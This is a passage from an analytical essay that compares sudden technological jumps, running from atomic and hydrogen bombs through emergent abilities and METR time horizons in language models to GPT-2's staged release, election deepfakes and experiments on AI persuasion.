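| Killed and missing | 83,600 | 70,000–80,000 | 1,850 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 5,300 | 15,000 | 1,000 |

The Tokyo raid and the Hiroshima bombing killed about the same number of people, and the Tokyo raid destroyed more than three times as much area. But the atomic bomb killed far more people per plane and per ton of bombs. The Tokyo raid killed about 300 people per plane, while the single plane that bombed Hiroshima killed about 75,000. Its bomb weighed about five tons, so it killed about 15,000 people per ton, compared with 50 per ton at Tokyo.

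The historian Alex Wellerstein prefers to compare deaths with the number of people at risk. In *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (2014), he estimates that the Tokyo raid killed at most 7 per cent of the people in the target area. For Hiroshima, he uses higher death tolls than the official report and estimates that 26 to 46 per cent of the city's population died, around five times the Tokyo rate. He also estimates that the Hiroshima bomb, if dropped on Tokyo, would have destroyed about a third of the area that burned in March but killed two to four times as many people. Moving the aiming point by one kilometre changed this estimate by tens of thousands of deaths.

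The Tokyo raid is also an unusually demanding comparison. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946), which produced the official figures, attributed to it about 185,000 of Japan's 806,000 civilian casualties from air attack. The average raid killed about a fortieth as many people as the Hiroshima bomb.

The survey's analysts calculated that 210 B-29s with 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have matched the destruction and casualties at Hiroshima. The United States had sent more planes than that to Tokyo, so by the substitution test the first bomb added little to what it could already do. But this holds only while atomic bombs are scarce, because an air force with 210 of them could use the same 210 planes against 210 cities.

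The precedent test also gives a mixed result. Air forces had been burning cities full of civilians for years, and Wellerstein agrees that the thinking behind the atomic attacks was not new. Heat and blast were familiar too. But the bomb also released a burst of neutrons and gamma rays, an unfamiliar effect that killed people up to an average of 3,000 feet from the point below the explosion. Radiation made the bomb more terrible, but what happened to the defences is stronger evidence of a break with precedent.

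Hundreds of approaching bombers gave a city time to sound the alarm, send up fighters and get some people into shelters or out of town. The two or three planes over Hiroshima looked like a weather or reconnaissance flight, which the Japanese saw often by that stage of the war. Wellerstein grants that these precautions didn't always work, but people had no time to take them against an unannounced atomic bomb.

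### Seven thousand years of progress

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* applies the trend test to the bomb, measuring the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. The result is a single figure, but calculating it takes judgement. AI Impacts normally assumes that a trend is either linear or exponential, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. Its researchers calculate the earlier rate from the first and last points of a chosen period, and they require at least two earlier points. They don't count progress that makes up for a long standstill as a jump. They call a jump "robust" only when one of them judges it a clear departure from an established trend, since a surprising point means little if the earlier data were sparse or erratic.

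Explosives are compared by the weight of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT. The best one in 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful.

Gunpowder, which dates from about the ninth century, has around half the power of TNT, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 had a little under twice the power of TNT. By a rough calculation, explosive power doubled about every 620 years over that period. At that rate, going from just under 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT would take a little over 11 doublings, or about 7,000 years, but it happened in three years. A straight-line trend, or an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. Under all three trends, the jump is well above the 100-year threshold for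 a large one.

The cost of an explosion shows no such jump. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime project is divided among the nine bombs built by 1946. This evidence is weak because the cost of a bomb comes from a pilot's answer to an admiral's question just before take-off, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of an ordinary bomb. AI Impacts also had no long record of earlier prices, so it could not calculate how many years of earlier progress a jump would equal.

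Explosive energy per dollar is also an imperfect measure of destruction per dollar. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, but the survey estimated that 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs would have done the same harm, because a single huge explosion wastes much of its force on whatever is nearest. But an attacker with atomic bombs also needs far fewer planes and crews. A forum post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, therefore compares the cost per death. It estimates that the wartime bombs, including the cost of the whole project, cost roughly as much per death as firebombing, and that the larger stockpile of 1950 would have cost about a tenth as much.

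AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests as one possible explanation that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and so improve it in many small steps. Armies cared more about cost than about power per kilogram. This is plausible, but power per kilogram determines how much destruction one aircraft can carry, which mattered a great deal to a city's defenders.

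### Winning wars and averting them

Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, worked out what this meant for defence within months of the bombing. In *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), he accepted the air officers' point that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but he thought the essential change was that the bomb did it in much less time.

Before the atomic bomb, defenders relied mainly on wearing the attacker down over time. Wartime analysts estimated that a bomber force could not keep up a campaign if it regularly lost one plane in ten, because only about a third of the original planes would be left after ten raids. A defence could therefore win even if it let nine planes in ten through. Brodie wrote that a defence against atomic bombs would lose its cities even if it shot down nine planes in ten. He gave the example of 28 August 1944, the defenders'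 best day of the German flying bomb campaign against England, when they stopped 97 of 101 bombs. If the four that got through had been atomic bombs, the result would have been a catastrophe.

The American way of preparing for war failed for the same reason. The United States had kept a small army in peacetime and expanded it after fighting began, using the factories and workers of its cities. An atomic attack would destroy those cities, so the armed forces would have to fight with the men and weapons they already had.

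Brodie's remedy was the threat of retaliation. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear the same treatment. Even a good chance of retaliation, or a belief that there was one, would make victory not worth having. He wanted the retaliatory force spread over many remote sites, stored underground where possible, and under a commander who could act even if the government had been destroyed. He wrote that the military establishment's main purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

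This is a nearly pure case of the response test. Brodie named the defences that had worked, explained why more fighters and guns would not restore them, and described what had to replace them. Governments later did much of what he recommended, putting missiles in buried silos and submarines, where an enemy would struggle to destroy them all. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against missiles, because each feared that such defences would tempt the other side to strike first or build more weapons. A similar agreement to limit defences against bombers would have made no sense for two enemies in 1940.

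Arms Control Wonk (2014) concedes that some of Brodie's predictions were wrong but considers nobody more prescient about the nuclear future. One weaker prediction was that armed forces could have "almost no other useful purpose" than preventing war. American forces soon fought in Korea and later in Vietnam and Iraq. Brodie later explained that he had mostly been thinking of war with the other great nuclear power. He also doubted that fear of the bomb would prevent its use without preventing the war itself. But India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and neither used one.

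### Doubts about the nuclear revolution

The political scientist John Mueller thinks that nuclear weapons made much less difference. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would have avoided a third world war even without them. Both had won the Second World War and were fairly content with the result, and both remembered how destructive it had been. He compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor and a fifth-floor window, where the higher jump is worse but anyone who enjoys life will avoid both.

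Robert Jervis replied in the same journal that leaders can persuade themselves to start a conventional war because they hope to win it quickly and with few losses, as Germany's leaders did in 1939. In an all-out nuclear war, the winner's cities would burn too, and this would be obvious beforehand. Brodie had similarly argued earlier that people in the 1930s dreaded war perhaps more than ever before, but that their dread did not stop men who thought aggression would bring them few losses.

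We can't know how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons, so Mueller may be right about what kept the superpowers from fighting. But that wouldn't undermine Brodie's claim that defences had failed, and a country can face a new danger even if its enemies have other reasons not to attack.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenge Brodie's remedy. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), they ask why great powers kept competing for weapons, allies and territory as before if the threat of retaliation makes them safe. They answer that a force able to retaliate is hard to build and can become vulnerable again as an enemy's missiles and sensors improve. In a model they published in 2006, a surprise American attack had a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces.

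Jervis explained the arms race by saying, as he had long argued, that American planners were behaving illogically by preparing to win a kind of war that nobody could win. This explanation preserves the theory as advice to states but weakens it as a description of what they do. Critics of the 2006 model, among them the Russian analyst Pavel Podvig, questioned its assumptions about Russian forces and about how well an attack would work. Even small doubts matter, because an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 separate targets has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all of them, and one surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to ruin a country.

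Lieber and Press still have a stronger case than Brodie on one point. He thought it would matter relatively little if one side had more bombs or better preparations, but the superpowers spent forty years acting as if it mattered a great deal. Retaliation was a new kind of defence, but governments had to keep repairing it, much as they had with the old kinds.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, most of the responses American officials considered were substantial but evolutionary, such as finding more uranium and building more bombs. But one was to develop a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", as fast as possible. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose atoms release energy when they fuse.

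The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, put the question to its scientific advisers. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort, although it thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it.

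The six wrote that the Super was "in a totally different category from an atomic bomb", mainly because its power had no natural upper limit. Once the fuel ignited, a designer could add more deuterium, which was cheap, until the bomb became too heavy to deliver, and a ship could carry almost any weight. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. (The area devastated grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy.) No commander could confine such destruction to a military target. Fermi and Rabi wrote that the weapon "enters the range of very great natural catastrophes". The committee also worried that radioactivity from a few such bombs might have worldwide effects.

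The case that the Super was only a larger bomb rests partly on the same report. In its main text, the committee described a difference of degree, writing that the Super would carry the policy of exterminating civilians "much further" than the atomic bomb had. It was unsure whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs would. The six also thought that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective for reprisal. On that reasoning, the Super did not change Brodie's argument, because cities had no adequate defence against either weapon. Supporters of the project also argued that building the Super was morally no different from building any other weapon, and that the Soviet Union would have one sooner or later. President Truman sided with them in January 1950.

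The trend test is little help so soon after an earlier break. By Grace's figures, the best explosive went from 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 to 5 million times in 1960, another ten doublings. That is more than 6,000 years of progress at the old chemical rate, but only about three years at the rate of 1942 to 1945, which would make the actual 15 years look slow. AI Impacts does not usually recognise a new, faster trend after a single jump, so under its rule the chemical rate would normally be the baseline, but an observer in 1949 had no good way to choose between the two rates.

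Events supported parts of both arguments. A hydrogen device that the United States tested in November 1952 released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, well within the committee's range. But the committee was wrong that smaller hydrogen bombs had no chance of being an economical alternative to atomic ones. A better design appeared in 1951, and most warheads in the American arsenal today use fusion while releasing far less energy than the committee had in mind.

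The worry about radioactivity proved better founded. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific released more than twice the expected energy. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders about 100 miles away and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The atomic bomb had overwhelmed the defences of cities at war, but fallout on this scale could reach people in countries at peace, far from any target. The remedy also had to be international, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test their weapons only underground.

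## Emergent abilities: whether models jump from one generation to the next

The power of explosives jumped in 1945 because physicists had found a new source of energy. AI developers have often built stronger models simply by making them larger and training them for longer, so it is less obvious why one generation should do something that the last one couldn't do at all. Wei, Tay and colleagues, many of them at Google, reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that this does happen. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results.

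One example is arithmetic. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) did far better. Google's LaMDA made a similar leap at 68 billion. Experts also misjudged what increasing a model's size could do. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later passed with much the same design and three times as many parameters.

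If a dangerous ability appeared in the same way, testing this year's model would give little warning about next year's. Wei and colleagues suggested that risks might emerge along with abilities.

### One sum scored two ways

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and each of five successive models is more likely than the last to get any given digit right. One examiner counts the wrong digits, and another gives a mark only when the whole answer is right.

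| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The examiner who marks digit by digit sees steady progress, while the one who marks only whole answers, on the same papers, sees almost no correct answers from the first three models and then a leap. In general, a model that gets each of *L* digits right with probability *p* makes *L*(1 − *p*) mistakes on average, but gets the whole answer right with probability *p* to the power *L*. This assumes that the digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

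They then gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems. The leap disappeared when they counted the errors in each answer instead of marking it simply right or wrong. When they added more questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance; the shorter test had too few questions to show this. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

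This is strong evidence against a mysterious change inside the models, but it is less reassuring about what they can do. A program with one wrong character may not run, so anyone who needs it to run has good reason to score it all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues had also anticipated part of the objection. They found that small models were already improving on a finer measure while their test scores stayed flat, but they couldn't predict from this when the scores would rise.

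### Attempts at prediction

Some later researchers found thresholds that a change of scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On two sets of exam questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The same threshold appeared under the Brier score, a continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make leaps disappear. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information-retrieval puzzle that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The puzzle is artificial, though, and nobody knows how many useful or dangerous abilities have such a threshold.

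Two papers from 2025 support opposite sides. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports sudden changes in small models on several continuous measures at once. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* instead derives sudden jumps from smooth improvement. If a model must get *N* words or word fragments right in a row, steady improvement on each one makes complete successes rise suddenly, and the researchers call this result predictable.

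Prediction has proved difficult in practice, and a curve that looks smooth afterwards is little help to a developer who couldn't have predicted it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliably forecasting performance on particular tasks as a challenge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models trained with similar amounts of computing differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions, and that test scores are only weakly tied to loss.

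### A task with 32 steps

The arithmetic of the five-digit sum has a larger effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has 32 steps, each step succeeds independently, and a single failure makes the whole task fail.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Longest task with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps |
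| 99% | 72% | 68 steps |

A model whose success rate on single steps rises from 90 to 98 per cent can go from nearly always failing a long task to finishing it more than half the time. Smooth progress can therefore cross a practical threshold suddenly. Halving the failure rate per step also roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage, so if the rate halves at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially without any jump.

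Real tasks often break these assumptions. If a model with a 90 per cent success rate on each step notices every failure and gets one fresh attempt, it completes 99 per cent of steps and finishes the task 72 per cent of the time. But some failures, such as setting off an alarm, rule out a second attempt, and a retry doesn't help if the model repeats its mistake.

Failures also cluster in particular tasks. A model that misunderstands one task in ten from the start, and does the rest perfectly, has an average success rate of 90 per cent per step, but it finishes 90 per cent of its tasks instead of 3 per cent. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reported this sort of clustering in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed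 results on the rest.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would.

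In estimates published in January, METR (2026) put the horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three and a half hours for GPT-5. The growth rate depends on the starting year. The horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024, which multiplies it by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

Some of this apparent speeding up comes from the choice of tasks. METR's previous task set gave doubling times of 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity. METR corrected a calculation error in March, so the January figures are not final.

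The newest models are too capable for METR to measure them well. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. It could already do some of METR's hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. The January task set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

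A horizon also depends on how much reliability the task requires. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on the older tasks, the model's horizon fell from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success to 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If the steps in a task were independent and the failure rate were constant, the horizon would have fallen only to about 93 minutes. So length alone doesn't explain the failures, and some fairly short tasks must have been hard for the model.

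Critics doubt that the results carry over to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR compared models with a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside AI companies and finds that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

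Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and a company's own staff would do the same work faster. Naam estimates that this makes up to a tenfold difference, which still leaves a three- or fourfold gap. He also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had predicted.

### A faster trend and a break in the trend

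The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the best score rose by 6 points a year among older models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024 and write out intermediate steps before they answer.

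A trend can jump to a new level at once, or it can become steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that a combination of the two fitted the data best. On the fitted lines, the first reasoning models were nearly five points above the older trend, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. This is far less than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. The steeper slope matters more, because it adds about 16 points to the old trend over two years.

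Individual generations look even less like leaps. The top score has risen quickly, but in many small steps. After the six-point rise from o1-mini to o1 in 2024, no model in Epoch's table beat the previous record by much more than three points, which is about the margin of error on a typical score.

The acceleration may not be general. It appeared in three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, and those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models. The fourth measure, which gives models few attempts at unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before the reasoning models. An earlier Epoch analysis dated the change to April 2024, months before the first reasoning model. Several accelerating curves without a sudden break also fit the data well.

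A newer dispute concerns progress at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's November investigation, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace. When he includes unreleased models, he sees a faster trend.

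Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam replies that part of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites economists who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

### From a curve to a threat

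To connect any of these curves to a threat, someone has to work out what level of performance the harm requires. Suppose a harmful software project would take a skilled person 32 hours, and a model has a horizon of four hours. The horizon must double three times, which would take about nine months at one doubling every 89 days, or nineteen months at one every 196. Officials would then know roughly how long they had to strengthen or replace a defence, though not the exact month. They would also have to choose the right success rate. A criminal who can make a hundred cheap attempts may need a model that works only occasionally, while one who gets a single chance needs a far more reliable one.

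The calculation is much less useful outside software. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A long software horizon would not show whether a model could have helped Aum Shinrikyo grow a working biological agent, one of the steps where the sect failed. Someone would have to test that step directly.

A regulator who looks only at the largest models can miss dangerous abilities. Wei and colleagues list 14 tests on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 more than twice its size did not. A trend can also reverse. On a test of truthfulness, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods, but the largest version of Google's Gopher did much better than chance on a multiple-choice version of the test.

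## GPT-2 and machine-made persuasion: a warning that came early

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest GPT-3 model, which followed in 2020. OpenAI had trained it on text from eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more in a matching style. Users often needed a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

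*Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. People had always written propaganda, but the main worry was that a machine might let them produce far more of it for less money. AI researchers normally published their models, so OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. People have made much the same claim about later generations of AI, and the evidence for it has changed considerably since 2019.

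### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, so it could look for misuse of each version before publishing the next. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | not reported |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
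| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

For *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), researchers had GPT-2 continue the opening of a real *New York Times* story about North Korea. According to the paper's methods appendix, 125 people took part in each arm of the first round. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes another test, in which 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for genuine *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

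The largest version of GPT-2 scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the version before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. The small difference was a reasonable argument for releasing that version, but a poor basis for judging models a hundred times larger. The survey also measured only whether people found an article credible, and people can find an article credible without changing their opinions.

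Detection was less reassuring. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, but OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more. If 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, a detector that classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly will catch 9,500 of them but also flag 49,500 human posts, so about five out of six flagged posts will be human. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about one in eleven will be. OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew, and wanted to supplement it with human judgement and data about the accounts behind the posts.

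OpenAI also looked for people misusing the model. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible abusers into unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored ones. They monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and few explicit plans, and most of the people discussing it understood little about the technology.

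This is fair evidence about the first two groups but much weaker evidence about the third, since government propagandists don't plan their campaigns on public forums, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that with extra training GPT-2 could produce white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist propaganda. So the model could do some of what OpenAI had feared, but there was little sign that anyone wanted to use it that way.

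### Replication and the charge of hype

Withholding a model helps only while other people can't build it. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own version of the full model and published it before OpenAI published the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied, and said that neither student had worked on language models before. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also replicated GPT-2, decided against publishing after talking to other researchers.

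From the start, many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the dangers of GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reports that researchers mostly called the model nothing special and suspected that OpenAI had withheld it to attract press coverage. In TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019), the researcher Lipton calls the results "interesting but not surprising" and says that any of dozens of strong labs might have produced them within a month or two. EFF, an American digital-rights group, thought the debate was worth having but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

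GPT-2 fails the test implied by Lipton's remark because it continued the existing trend rather than jumping ahead of it. That made withholding the model less useful, since rivals were close behind. But it doesn't show that the model was harmless, because steady progress can still reach a dangerous level. EFF made the critics' stronger point, because OpenAI had not shown that anyone running a disinformation campaign was short of text. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage had prompted much of the discussion of misuse they found. That discussion had declined by mid-May.

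### Demand, attention and cheap fakes

The same fears returned before the American election of 2020, and again in 2023 when Meta released a much stronger model, LLaMA, for anyone to download. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that such fears were overblown. Misinformation was already cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user saw very little of it. A small group of very active users consumed most of it, and they sought it out because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. A machine that wrote more false articles would not create more such readers or give anyone more time to read.

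They made a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved falsehoods. Because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news for its net effect to favour misinformation. Someone would also still have to pay to get tailored messages to the individuals they were written for, and earlier studies of personalised political advertising had found small effects at best. Nearly all this evidence came from rich democracies, and the three authors accepted that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

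The 2024 elections gave researchers a chance to check this warning. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They judged whether the maker of each item meant to deceive. For the deceptive items, they estimated what a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor would have charged to make something similar.

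In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to read out what he typed. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Someone could have made the content in any of these 39 deceptive cases without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. People often made misleading content without AI, for example by slowing down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. One American count of misinformation about the 2024 election found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-generated items.

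This is the substitution test, and for single fakes the result is convincing. The best-known case was a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the New Orleans street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. A human impersonator would have cost more, but hardly enough to stop the political consultant behind the call. Existing rules on automated calls also covered it, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million.

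The method has two weaknesses. The first is that a few hundred dollars is a small sum for one video, but 10,000 items at $300 each would cost $3 million, so the saving could matter to someone who needed volume. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that extra fakes would compete for the same viewers, most of whom already agree with the message. The second is that the database holds only cases that somebody noticed. A machine-written forum comment is probably less likely to attract reporters than a president's cloned voice, and OpenAI had warned about machine-written text.

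Later work mostly agrees on what happened in 2024 but not on why. *Don't Panic Yet* concludes that the large predicted effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues that explanations based on quality, cost and distribution focus too much on technology. It found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious or flattering, because a hidden, hostile fake could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. If so, they held back partly because they feared legal trouble and exposure, which would do less to deter a foreign government.

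### Conversations instead of articles

Simon and his co-authors mention in a footnote that chatbots might form relationships with large numbers of people and then feed them misinformation, but they set this possibility aside as entirely speculative. The strongest newer evidence is about similar but much shorter conversations with chatbots.

Two large experiments appeared in 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, a team led by Kobi Hackenburg had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less, much as the sceptics of 2023 had expected. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*,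 published in *Nature*, chatbots argued for real candidates. More than 2,300 Americans took part, and a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved by around ten points.

Neither experiment settled whether a machine could beat people who persuade professionally or competitively. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that first appeared in June 2026. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted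 with a model about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been due to chance.

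The advantage seems to come from speed. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of people and models, those that made more checkable claims per conversation changed more minds, and false claims, which participants could hardly tell from true ones, seemed to work about as well. Quantity seems to matter a great deal once someone is paying attention, although Simon and his co-authors had argued that more misinformation would achieve little because people's attention is limited.

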